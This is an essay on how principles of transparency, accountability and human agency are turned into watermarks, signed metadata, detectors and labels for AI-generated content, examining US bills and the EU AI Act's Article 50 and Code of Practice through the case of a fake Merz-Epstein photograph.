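# Turning ethical principles into technical mechanisms for AI-generated content

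## The principles and the tools

AI systems now produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot distinguish from human work. In response, lawmakers, companies and ethics bodies have asked for much the same things from everyone who makes or spreads AI-generated content: transparency, accountability and respect for human agency. AI-generated content means anything an AI system produced or substantially altered.

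Engineers have to turn those words into something a computer can do. They attach signed records to files, embed hidden patterns called watermarks in the content, keep copies of what a system produced, write software that looks for these traces, and put visible notices next to the result. By October 2026, more than 180 billion images and videos carried Google's watermark, SynthID, according to *Google開放AI浮水印偵測 查不到就是真照片？* (2026), an article distributed by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). The tools differ in how much of a principle they preserve, and a single picture can show the difficulties.

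### A picture reaches a newspaper

In early September 2026, a fake photograph of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, posing with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein circulated on X. Suppose someone sends it to a newspaper. It looks real and would be a major story, and an editor has an hour to decide whether to print it.

The picture began with a provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. (Sometimes two companies split that role. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which sells products built on OpenAI's models.) At the moment of generation, the provider can know more about the picture's origin than anyone who handles it later will. Because its system made the file, the provider can establish that the picture is synthetic, when it was made and, with the right records, which account asked for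 it. But only the user knows whether the picture was meant as a joke or as a forgery.

The platform gets a file and an account name. If the file still carries a machine-readable mark of AI origin, the platform can read it by checking with software for that kind of mark. A notice the user puts beside the picture is easier to lose. The head of a Michigan credit union lost her job and received death threats after an AI-generated image of her family in "Lake America" sweatshirts spread without its disclosure label, according to IBTimes UK's *CEO Vows Never To Use AI Again After Fake Shirt Photo* (2026).

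Most of this knowledge doesn't reach the editor, who has only a file, a sender and a caption from which to work out where the picture came from. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, did this for the Merz picture in *Fact Check* (2026). It found an invisible watermark in the earliest versions, which pointed to Google's AI, and found that the case and document numbers visible on early versions matched nothing in the US Justice Department's Epstein library. An editor with a later copy, perhaps cropped or photographed off a screen, might have found no watermark. The newspaper's reader has even less to go on, with only the printed picture, the caption and the paper's reputation.

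In the opinion piece *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. 'Proof'*, Slager (2026) recounts how the American outlet Axios tried in October 2026 to debunk a claim about a candidate speaking in front of an upturned flag, using an AI-generated image as evidence. Newsrooms can also make the opposite mistake and reject a real photograph. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector reported five images as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians who had shared them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

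Knowing an image's origin may not tell an editor whether it is truthful. In an example from 中央社, a genuine photograph of a flood becomes false news when someone reposts it years later as today's flood in another city. Conversely, someone may have used an AI tool only to tidy up a corner of a truthful picture.

### What the principles demand

Principles this broad are hard to disagree with and hard to check. But each contains narrower requirements that one can test by observing what happens to a picture.

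| Principle | Demand | Test on the newspaper's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The people affected can learn what they need | The editor and the reader can find out whether an AI system made or altered the picture |
| | They learn it in time | The editor knows before printing, the reader before believing or sharing |
| | They get it in a form they can use | Neither needs privileged access or statistical training to understand the answer |
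| Accountability | Someone identifiable must explain | An editor, a court or a regulator can name a person or organisation and put questions to them |
| | Someone else can judge the explanation | A particular body has the standing to find that they acted wrongly |
| | Consequences can follow | They stand to lose money, access or reputation |
| Human agency | People can decide | Photographers know when they are using an AI tool, and readers can weigh the picture for themselves |
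| | People can refuse | They can turn down a tool, a mark or a record without giving up their work |
| | People can correct | Someone who finds a wrong mark or label can get it changed |

Timing is easy to overlook. Lead Stories published its check on 8 September, three days after the X post it examined, so anyone who shared the picture in between learned of its origin too late to act on it. Information can also come in a form that is hard to use. Susser and colleagues imagine a professor who is told there is a 68% likelihood that a student's essay contains synthetic content, and who concludes with far too much confidence that the student cheated.

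The demands under accountability come from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability in terms of two parties. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined career. The forum need not impose them itself, and many ombudsmen can expose a wrong but have no power to punish it. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing out information. He was writing about European public bodies, but his definition also applies fairly easily to a provider, a user or a newspaper.

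It also separates accountability from transparency, which people often treat as the same thing. Bovens argues that open government gives a forum material to work with but does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. A watermark has a similar limit. The one in the Merz picture traced it to a company's AI, but not to the person who requested the picture or the accounts that spread it. By contrast, the Russian embassy in South Africa posted a supposed selfie of Vladimir Putin among other leaders at the September 2026 BRICS summit, so the publisher was known but the image's origin was less certain. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) relied on three online detectors and on the absence of the image from credible news coverage.

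Human agency is the loosest of the three principles, partly because the people involved want different things. In November 2026, The New York Times told freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. The newspaper warned that the program uses AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can leave metadata that identifies a photograph as AI-generated. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), a summary on the news site anoni.net, reports Adobe's explanation that its apps write these entries automatically whenever someone uses a qualifying generative tool, that the law requires them and that users cannot turn them off. Readers have good reason to prefer a mark that photographers cannot switch off, but this leaves photographers who want to keep the new tools with no way to refuse it. The Times responded by keeping its freelancers on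 older software.

Correction may be no easier. Google changed its detector after a fact-checking organisation investigated it, and few photographers have that kind of help. Agency can also conflict with accountability. A record of who generated what helps a court find the user, but it also helps anyone else who wants to watch users. Susser and colleagues raise this risk about watermarks that identify individual accounts, and they suspect that the usefulness of these watermarks for surveillance could end up driving their adoption.

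### Five tools, and the difference between marks and labels

Signed provenance metadata is information about where a file came from and how it was changed. It is attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that lets software detect tampering. The open industry standard for it is C2PA, known to the public as Content Credentials.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that people normally cannot perceive but a matching detector can find. Because it is part of the picture or text, it can survive some handling that strips a file's metadata.

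A log is a provider's record of what its system produced, and sometimes for whom. The provider can also store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the content, and use it to match a later copy to the original.

A detector is software that checks for a mark and reports whether it is present. The result is only as reliable as the detector's coverage and error rate allow.

A label is a sign of AI origin that people can see or hear, such as a line of text under a photograph or a spoken notice before a recording. Of the five tools, only labels reach people who were not already suspicious.

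Srinivasan (2024) warned in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that a developer could build a detector only for its own watermark, so anyone checking a picture would have to try one tool after another. Coverage has improved since then. Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026, and it also covers content from partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, as 中央社 reported. Some image generators still use other marks, and some open-source ones use none. If the editor's check comes back negative, it shows only that the tool found no mark it supports.

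Signed metadata and watermarks are both marks, which software reads. A digital signature should break when someone alters the file, while a watermark should still be detectable after a fair amount of alteration, as Susser and colleagues put it. Labels are for people to read, but everyday usage blurs the distinction between marks and labels. The "AI labels" in the Photoshop dispute are entries in a file's metadata, which readers of a printed page never see. Srinivasan counts the five coloured squares at the bottom of images from OpenAI's DALL-E as a simple watermark, although anyone can see them.

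The difference matters in practice because turning a mark into a label takes judgement. Someone must choose which marks to look for, how much AI editing is enough to mention, and how to word the label. Meta labels some content on its platforms based on such marks. Susser and colleagues recount that it changed its policy after users complained that authentic photographs with some AI retouching were getting the same label as images generated entirely by AI.

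### Early proposals

All three principles appear in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An expert group set up by the Commission presented the guidelines, which contain seven requirements, in April 2019, after a public consultation on the draft drew more than 500 comments. Under the guidelines, AI systems should let people make informed decisions, people should be aware that they are interacting with an AI system, and those responsible should provide for audits and redress. In July 2020 the group followed up with a self-assessment checklist for developers and for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work. The guidelines' wording about interaction suits a chatbot better than a picture. An editor who opens an emailed photograph is not interacting with an AI system in any ordinary sense, and would not see a notice shown on the generator's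 screen.

In *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, written two months before the release of ChatGPT, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2022) wanted machine-generated text to carry a sign of its origin within the text itself. Using a newspaper as one example, they argued that readers will not trust an AI system's article as they trust a journalist's. They also argued that nobody answers for it in the same way, because people are responsible for what they write and a language model does not understand its words. They therefore asked for a watermark in every sufficiently long machine-written text, one that would not disturb reading and that an attentive person could find without a secret key. They criticized earlier techniques for hiding messages in text because only insiders could read the messages.

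Grinbaum and Adomaitis based their own suggestion on the "Bible code", a discredited claim that evenly spaced letters in the Hebrew text of Genesis spell out hidden facts about famous rabbis. A language model could produce such a code on purpose, for instance by making every 256th letter spell out "GPT" repeatedly, or by placing an "o" every 64 characters. At the wider spacing, one spelling of GPT takes up 768 characters, so a news item of 3,000 characters has room for only eleven code letters. An editor who cuts one word near the top pushes all the later ones out of place. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also wanted the code to resist deliberate removal, which seems unlikely if any attentive reader can find the pattern.

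Wright (2022) raised a simpler objection in a summary of *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, written under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Wright suggested that a plain label reading "machine-generated" might do more against manipulation than a watermark people have to decipher. That is surely right for the newspaper's reader. But Grinbaum and Adomaitis had already conceded that people project feelings onto a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, which limits a label as much as a hidden code. They called the watermark a necessary step but did not expect it to stop manipulation or fake news on its own.

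Alistair Knott, of Victoria University of Wellington, and colleagues proposed that before releasing a model to the public, its developer should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting what the model produces. Anyone could then submit a text or a picture and ask whether that model had made it, wholly or in part. The proposal first appeared in July 2023 in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, a report by experts at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body. The group's argument, as it developed, was roughly that better generators leave fewer accidental traces, so a reliable detector will depend on something the developer builds in or keeps. The group concluded that developers should therefore be responsible for detection. It did not want the law to prescribe a method, and suggested that developers might use a watermark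 or a private log that works like a plagiarism checker.

In a 2024 talk, *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content*, Knott raised the concern that AI-generated content can escape the institutions societies rely on to make organisations answer for what they publish: libel law, journalists' codes of conduct and reputation. One person can also now produce far more of this content than before. Knott denied that AI content is always worse than human content or that fake news comes only from AI.

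The proposal is weakest for openly published models. As Srinivasan notes, anyone can run a copy of such a model on their own machine, and the developer no longer sees what it generates. Knott's group accepted that enforcement would be harder in these cases. Susser and colleagues doubt more generally that watermarks are suited to judging individual items, because the evidence is statistical and a determined person can remove the watermark. They would rather use watermarks as epidemiologists use wastewater, to estimate how much AI-generated content is circulating in a given place. Such estimates could be valuable to a streaming service or a university, but they would not much help the editor decide about a single picture.

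## How a principle becomes a technical requirement

Engineers cannot test software for "transparency" until somebody chooses something narrower to test, such as a property that a file either has or lacks. In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed the values hierarchy, a way to make that choice openly and in steps.

### The values hierarchy

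*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes three levels. The top level is a value, a general description of something worth having. The middle level consists of norms, which state what respecting the value means in a particular setting. The bottom level consists of design requirements, which an engineer can build and test.

The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture in which Van de Poel applied this method to housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that hens should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, which is less than a sheet of A4 paper, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. An audience member asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery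 cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally, but said his method does not cover it.

The same value can lead to different technical requirements, depending on what people take it to mean. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need an interface where they can choose who sees what and change their minds. If it means that information should go only where people consider it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, designers have to set rules for data sharing in advance and build them into the app.

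Designers cannot get from one level to the next by logic alone. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, stress that a norm which suits one setting may be insufficient or irrelevant in another, and that people may dispute it. The lower element exists for the sake of the higher one. It may be a means to the higher element or a goal that contributes to it, or it may only enable the higher element or remove an obstacle to it. These distinctions help designers see what else has to be in place, since something that only enables a result does not produce it without further work.

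### From "readers should not be deceived" to a mark in a file

One ethical value is that readers should not be deceived. A picture, such as the fake one of Merz with Epstein, can deceive them about the event it seems to show or about how it was made. The norm "readers can learn that a picture is synthetic" covers only how it was made. This norm is useful because it concerns a definite fact that the provider is well placed to establish, but it leaves out many of the ways in which pictures mislead. It does not cover the reposted flood photograph, for example, because that photograph is not synthetic. The norm also leaves out the maker's intention, so a cartoon that fools nobody counts the same as a forgery.

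"Can learn" is also weaker than "knows". If readers could have checked the picture but didn't, the norm is met even though they are still deceived. Meeting the norm is therefore not enough to uphold the value. It isn't always necessary either, since an editor who refuses to print the Merz picture protects the newspaper's readers without telling them anything about AI.

The requirement one level further down is "the file carries a mark that survives compression". It adds a test that an engineer can run by generating a thousand pictures, saving them again as smaller JPEG files, and counting how many marks the detector still finds. The test is sensible because people compress pictures when they send or upload them. But the requirement no longer mentions the reader. A hidden mark informs nobody until someone runs a detector and passes on the result, so in Aizenberg and van den Hoven's terms it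 only enables the norm. The requirement does not call for a detector, access to one, or a label, and a system that also marked genuine photographs would meet it.

Robustness is how well a watermark withstands ordinary changes and deliberate attempts to remove it, and surviving compression is only one kind. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image watermark that withstands cropping but not compression. It is neither stronger nor weaker than one that withstands compression but not cropping, so a designer has to decide which kind of damage matters more.

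The engineer still lacks a numerical threshold. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) offers one in a prototype scorecard, which gives the top score to a watermark that remains detectable in at least 95% of cases after JPEG compression down to 20% quality. This technical threshold also determines how many synthetic images may reach an editor without a detectable watermark.

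Designers can also work up the hierarchy from the bottom by asking what a requirement is for. A mark that survives compression could serve a different purpose. Nemecek and colleagues mention that models can deteriorate when developers train them on AI-generated material, so AI companies have their own reason to recognise it. For that purpose, a detector inside the company is enough. The marked file could be identical, but it wouldn't help the newspaper editor, who has no access to the detector.

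### Why the gap persists

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published statements on AI ethics. These statements seemed to have converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt thought the resemblance was falsely reassuring. Compared with medicine, AI development lacks common aims and fiduciary duties (duties to put first the interests of the person who relies on you). It also lacks a professional history with its own norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

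The missing fiduciary duty matters a good deal for AI-generated pictures. A doctor owes a duty to the patient, but the newspaper's reader is usually not the image generator's customer, and the customer may prefer unmarked content. Fábrega and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if OpenAI watermarked its output. People don't always do what they say they will in surveys, but a company would have to take the figure seriously.

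In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues set out to build a typology that would help practically minded developers apply ethics at each stage of building a machine-learning system. The debate had concentrated on principles, the "what" of AI ethics, and they wanted to supply some of the missing "how". Their approach is a reasonable way to organise one team's work, but a synthetic picture causes most of its problems after those stages, when it passes through people and companies the developer does not control.

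Even with better methods, companies would still have commercial reasons to do little. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark without letting outsiders test it. A robust system costs money to run and protect, and the first company to adopt one may lose users to a competitor that doesn't mark its output. The rules may also change. In January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded the executive order in which the previous administration had called for watermarking tools.

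### The proxy problem

A mark's ability to survive compression is a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for the principle the mechanism is meant to serve. People can build a mechanism that has this property and still fail to serve the principle.

*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes a hypothetical tax office that builds an algorithm to pick out suspicious returns. The designers want it to be free from bias, so they set a requirement that it not use ethnicity. It can still use postal codes, which in many places reveal much the same thing. Even if the designers forbid those too, the algorithm might learn bias from the past decisions of the officials who trained it. In both cases, the algorithm could be biased while still meeting the original requirement.

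The formal account in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) helps to explain this. It models a norm as a constraint, which conduct either meets or violates, and a value as something conduct can promote to a greater or lesser degree. In a situation *s*, an agent chooses from the actions its norms accept, picking the action *a* with the highest *v*(*s*, *a*), where *v* measures how far the action promotes the value. For an agent that cares only about norms, *v* is zero everywhere, so any acceptable action is as good as another.

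A provider that has to put a mark in every picture and wants only to comply has no reason to prefer a mark that newspapers can check over one that only its own staff can check. If it wants to maximize profit instead, it will choose the most profitable mark that meets the requirement. Sileno and Zurek also warn that the constraints may not promote the values behind them, so somebody has to keep assessing whether they do.

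A principle needs a checkable proxy to be binding. If companies were simply ordered not to let readers be deceived, nobody could tell who had obeyed. Sileno and Zurek point out that observers can often assess conduct as it happens, while consequences may come late and be hard to attribute. An inspector with the right detector can check a file for a mark in seconds. Finding out whether readers were deceived requires studying the readers, and even then the fault might lie with the provider, the platform or the newspaper.

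A proxy can also be too vague to test. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires hidden disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible, but sets no numerical standard. Suppose the same wording applied to text. Nemecek and colleagues generated five texts with an open Google model and an open-source implementation of SynthID's text watermark, then had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each one. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals and in none of the ten reworked versions. Five texts are too few to establish a failure rate, and all the scores were so close to the detection threshold that a slightly lower threshold would have changed several results. But even a much larger experiment could not show whether the watermark complied, because the rule sets no pass mark.

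I find the case for proxies convincing, provided that someone goes back to check the target.

 The Delft report describes energy-saving light bulbs that met their efficiency requirement and still disappointed, because people responded by installing more lamps.

### What legislators asked for

Fábrega and colleagues studied how legislators turn ethical principles into technical requirements. They searched legislation trackers and government websites for documents published between 1 January 2022 and 3 January 2025. They ended up with 49 documents, 43 of them legislative: ten bills from the US Congress, 32 bills and laws from 18 states, and the EU's AI Act. The other six were guidance, briefings and similar papers from government bodies. Only seven of the 43 legislative documents became law, and most of the rest lapsed when a legislative session ended.

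Two researchers coded the documents, tagging passages by topic and comparing their results. They coded the first 31 documents over six rounds and arrived at 56 codes under 13 themes. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then coded the remaining documents independently. They derived six parameters from the codes to describe a bill on AI-generated content.

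| Parameter | What the 43 legislative documents contain |
|---|---|
| Content covered | Any use of AI: 17. "Substantial" use or similar: 8. Use that changes the meaning or makes fake content look real: 15. Undefined: 3 |
| Situations covered | General: 20. Specific, such as election advertising: 23. With exceptions: 6 |
| Duties | Users must disclose: 26. Providers must add disclosures: 14. Government bodies must develop standards: 10. Nobody may remove disclosures: 7 |
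| Accepted mechanisms | Broadly described: 38. Specific types: 5 |
| Requirements on the mechanism | Qualitative: 26. Specific: 25. None: 7 |
| Penalties | Money: 13. Those of an existing statute: 8. None mentioned: 22 |

A document can count more than once within a single row. The published figures are off by one bill (35 bills with requirements and seven without make 42), but this doesn't affect anything important.

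Half the documents mention no penalty, although a few of these only call for standards. By Bovens's definition, a duty with no possible consequence does not make anyone accountable. The preference for duties on users is also awkward, because such duties are fairly easy to enforce against a political campaign but very hard to enforce against an anonymous account that posts a fake picture of a chancellor.

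The bills tend to be most exact about what is easiest to inspect. Of the 28 that require a notice people can perceive, 24 regulate its appearance, such as its font size. One Pennsylvania bill called for a mark covering 30% of the content with at least 50% opacity. Robustness is the only technical property of the marks that the bills mention, and only ten documents mention it, always in general terms. None deals with forged marks or with false positives, where a detector reports a mark that isn't there. Yet Fábrega and colleagues explain that, with most current mechanisms, someone who has enough marked samples can learn to put the same mark on other content. A provider's watermark in an offensive image is therefore weak evidence that the provider's system made it.

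Six bills require as much robustness as is technically feasible. Taken literally, this would ruin the content, since the most robust visible watermark covers the whole picture. Fábrega and colleagues doubt that courts would read the bills this way, but developers still don't know what to build. A better approach is satisficing, which is part of Van de Poel's account of value conflicts. It means setting a minimum for each value, here robustness and picture quality, and accepting any design that meets every minimum.

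Other demands are impossible to meet in full. Every bill that puts the duty on providers applies it broadly to what their models produce. But a model that has to answer with a single vowel, or with the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*, has no room to vary its words, so it cannot embed a hidden pattern. Some bills also require the disclosure to identify the tool or give the date and time of creation, but a text watermark can typically hold only a few bits of information, and these details may expose the person who made the content.

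Detection is the plainest example of the proxy problem. Of the 14 bills that require imperceptible disclosure, only two, both from California, mention how anyone would detect it. Read literally, the other twelve would allow a provider to comply with a watermark that nobody can detect.

Bans on removing disclosures can apply to people who have done nothing wrong. Compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a text can destroy a watermark, and researchers have to remove watermarks to learn how robust they are. Of the seven bills with such a ban, only Ohio's limits it to people who intend to conceal that the content is AI-generated.

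The six other policy documents show that parts of government understood these problems better than the bills suggest. A European Parliament briefing discusses false positives and forged watermarks. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the weaknesses of several techniques and calls for research into how to design labels. Fábrega and colleagues want legislators to weigh these trade-offs themselves instead of leaving them to engineers. They also want legislators to explain how marking AI content would reduce a given harm, since people committed fraud and spread false news long before AI.

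### Standards, audits and penalties

Nemecek and colleagues propose to close the gap with three layers of rules. The technical layer would replace phrases such as "difficult to remove" with shared tests. A public library of these tests would apply standard changes to watermarked content (paraphrasing and translation for text, compression and cropping for images, added noise for audio) and record how often the detector still found the watermark. It would also record how often the detector wrongly flagged human-made content, which must be below 0.1% for the top score. NIST would certify the results, and a faster-moving consortium would maintain the tests.

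In the audit layer, outsiders would check the system a company actually runs. They would submit test content and see only the detector's results, because full access could help an attacker remove or forge the watermark. Enough queries could still reveal information about the watermark, so the company would limit their number. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the watermark's settings, which would expose any later change to them. Audits would take place before release, at intervals afterwards, and after any serious failure.

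The enforcement layer would require certification for use in settings such as elections and education. Companies that failed or refused an audit could be fined, be named on a public list or lose permission to operate in a regulated sector. Nemecek and colleagues concede that this would slow development, burden small firms and open-source projects most, and run into conflicting national rules. People could also bypass the requirements by modifying copies of open models. The researchers still consider voluntary promises too weak, because companies can keep them with minimal or symbolic measures.

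The proposal would supply much of what the bills lack, including a pass mark, an independent examiner and a penalty. The pass mark would be hard to set. For text, the scorecard gives its top score only to watermarks that survive more than 90% of paraphrasing tools, and in the small SynthID test, none of the five paraphrased texts kept a detectable watermark. If regulators required the top score, providers might have no watermark that qualifies. Accepting a lower score would mean deciding how much unmarked text the public should tolerate, which laboratory tests can't settle. Aizenberg and van den Hoven would involve the people affected in that decision through interviews, surveys and early prototypes. The scorecard covers robustness, error rates and access to a detector, but not whether readers learn the result.

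## How European law turned transparency into a specification

Most of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues collected never became law, but the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. European officials and experts have since written two long documents on what its rules for AI-generated content mean in practice, and companies have begun to build products to meet those rules.

### From recital to article

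An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. Recitals 132 to 136 of the AI Act deal with impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation on a large scale, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under Recital 133, providers should build in technical solutions that mark an AI system's output and make it possible to detect that a machine produced it. The recital lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logs and fingerprints as examples but does not specify which to use.

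Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes transparency a legal duty. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, so that it is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Under Article 50(5), people must receive all of this information "at the latest at the time of the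 first interaction or exposure".

The recitals are about deception, while Article 50 addresses the narrower question of where content came from. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) acknowledges this, noting that a label is not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy.

### Providers mark, deployers label

A company can be a provider, a deployer or both. A company that offers an image generator in the EU under its own name is a provider, wherever it has its headquarters and whether or not it charges. It must add the hidden mark and provide a way to detect it. An advertising agency that uses the generator to make a deepfake of a celebrity is a deployer and must add the visible label.

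Deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark to meet their own duty to disclose. The European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools or extra steps. The EU offers a free icon that deployers can use for this disclosure.

However, many people who spread fake pictures are not deployers. Someone who makes a deepfake privately and posts it on social media is outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money from that kind of activity. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks, and the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to deal with disinformation risks.

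If a private person made the picture of Merz with Epstein, neither that person nor X would have to label it. Even a newspaper that printed it in good faith would apparently not have to, because it had no authority over the use of the AI system. The provider's hidden mark would then be the only trace of AI origin that the Act guarantees.

### Four criteria and their limits

The European Commission's guidelines define the four qualities that a provider's marks and detectors must have together. The Code turns each definition into something a company can test.

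| Criterion | What the marks and detectors must do | How a company that signs the Code tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Detect the provider's marks and let people tell its system's output from other content | Assess whether people can reach the detector and understand its answer; there is no numerical measure |
| Reliable | Identify the output accurately in normal conditions, across everything the system produces | Measure error rates on unaltered content of varied length, size and subject, including content from elsewhere |
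| Robust | Identify it after common alterations and deliberate attacks | Measure the same error rates after, for example, cropping, paraphrasing or printing and scanning, and after attempts to remove or copy the mark |
| Interoperable | Work across companies and systems, whichever marks they use | Use standard signed metadata now, and connect watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |

Unlike the American bills, the Code covers forged marks and false positives. Its robustness tests also include photographing a screen.

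The Commission treats "technically feasible" as an objective standard. Providers must do what available technology allows for their kind of system, whatever their resources, but they need not use methods that nobody has yet developed or brought to market. "State of the art" means mature methods accepted in the field as good practice, which can be well behind the latest research. Providers must keep up as that practice improves. Cost is a separate consideration, and in a few defined cases the Commission lets providers do less because the full measures would bring the public little benefit.

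A European provider can therefore cite accepted practice, but it has no pass mark. If its watermark survives cropping in 80% of tests, the provider cannot tell from either document whether that is enough. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies that sign the Code test against their own benchmarks.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that no technical solution currently meets all four criteria. The Code largely agrees, at least about single techniques, so it asks for two layers. The Commission judges the layers as a whole, so a robust watermark can make up for fragile metadata, and openly readable metadata can make up for a watermark that needs its maker's detector. This works less well once a picture has lost its metadata and the editor depends on the watermark alone.

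### What the Code asks of providers

Six independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The first draft, of 17 December 2025, already stated that no single marking technique was sufficient, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Cooley. In the milder second draft, the drafters made some measures optional because they judged them to go beyond the Act, LexisNexis (2026) reported in March. The final version followed on 10 June 2026.

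Three words show how binding each measure is. "Will" introduces a measure that signatories must carry out and that authorities will monitor. "Encouraged" introduces one that the drafters recommend but the law does not require. "May" leaves the choice to the signatory.

| Area | Binding on signatories | Encouraged or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Signed metadata where the file format allows it; a hidden watermark, except in very short text | Logs or fingerprints; the names of the AI system and provider; a button for adding a visible label |
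| Existing marks | Make best efforts to keep metadata on material that users feed in; forbid users to tamper with it; sell no tools made for defeating marks | Preserve metadata on platforms and search engines they run |
| Detection | A detector for every kind of mark used, free in most cases, with understandable results | Detection of AI content that has lost its marks; detectors built into platforms |
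| Testing | Tests before release and regularly afterwards; records for the authorities; correction of confirmed faults | Tests by outside experts; studies of whether people understand the results |

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for it. Text under 200 tokens, about 150 words, needs no mark. The Code sets this threshold because a watermark in shorter text often cannot reach even a basic level of reliability. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended the threshold on grounds of quality. When critics complained that watermarks make AI writing worse, she replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. The exemption covers most social media posts, comments and product reviews, which are easy ways to mislead people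 in large numbers.

Recital 133 listed logs and fingerprints beside watermarks, but signatories may now use them only as a supplement. The drafters mention privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of keeping such records at scale. The restriction rules out the simplest version of Knott's proposal, in which a provider could choose to rely on a private log alone.

The promise to keep existing marks covers only metadata, so an AI editing tool that repaints a picture could erase another company's watermark and still comply. The drafters made exceptions for good-faith processing, security audits and research, which most of the American bans on removing disclosures lacked. Providers of open-source systems need only state in their documentation that users should keep the metadata intact. This is a weak safeguard, but the drafters did not want to interfere with open licences.

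Under the Code, every signatory must give media, fact-checkers, researchers and authorities free and unlimited access to its detector. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge other people who use an expensive detector very heavily. A signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still finds old marks.

Nemecek and colleagues wanted independent audits, but the Code leaves outside testing optional, so the company chooses the tests. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products under EU law, can demand the company's records and access to its marks and detectors, but they have to judge afterwards whether the tests were well chosen.

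Signing is voluntary, and the Commission insists that the Code adds no duties to those in the Act and that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies still have good reasons to sign. Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories have done what they promised, and may count it in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's, point by point, so the Code is in effect the benchmark for them too.

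### Where the duty narrows

Article 50(5) seems to require that people learn about a picture's origin when they first see it, and for deployers it roughly does. Deployers who sign the Code must place the label where people will recognise it immediately, without having to do anything.

In paragraph 77 of the guidelines, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" differently for providers. A provider must supply the detector's result, and first exposure happens when someone opens the detector to verify a piece of content. A reader who scrolls past a fake picture without questioning it has not reached that moment, so the provider is still on time if the reader becomes suspicious and checks the picture a week later.

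This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 143, where the Commission discusses marks and labels together and treats first exposure as any moment when a person is reasonably likely to encounter the output and perceive the disclosure. Under paragraph 142, information is not clear if people can easily miss it in normal conditions, for instance because it sits under layers of menus. A hidden watermark would fail that test. The Commission avoids the problem by treating the detector's answer, rather than the marked picture, as the information.

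Its reading is defensible. Article 50(2) requires only marks that software can read. If providers also had to inform every viewer on sight, they would need to put visible labels on everything their systems make, including harmless drawings, and the narrower duty on deployers would add little.

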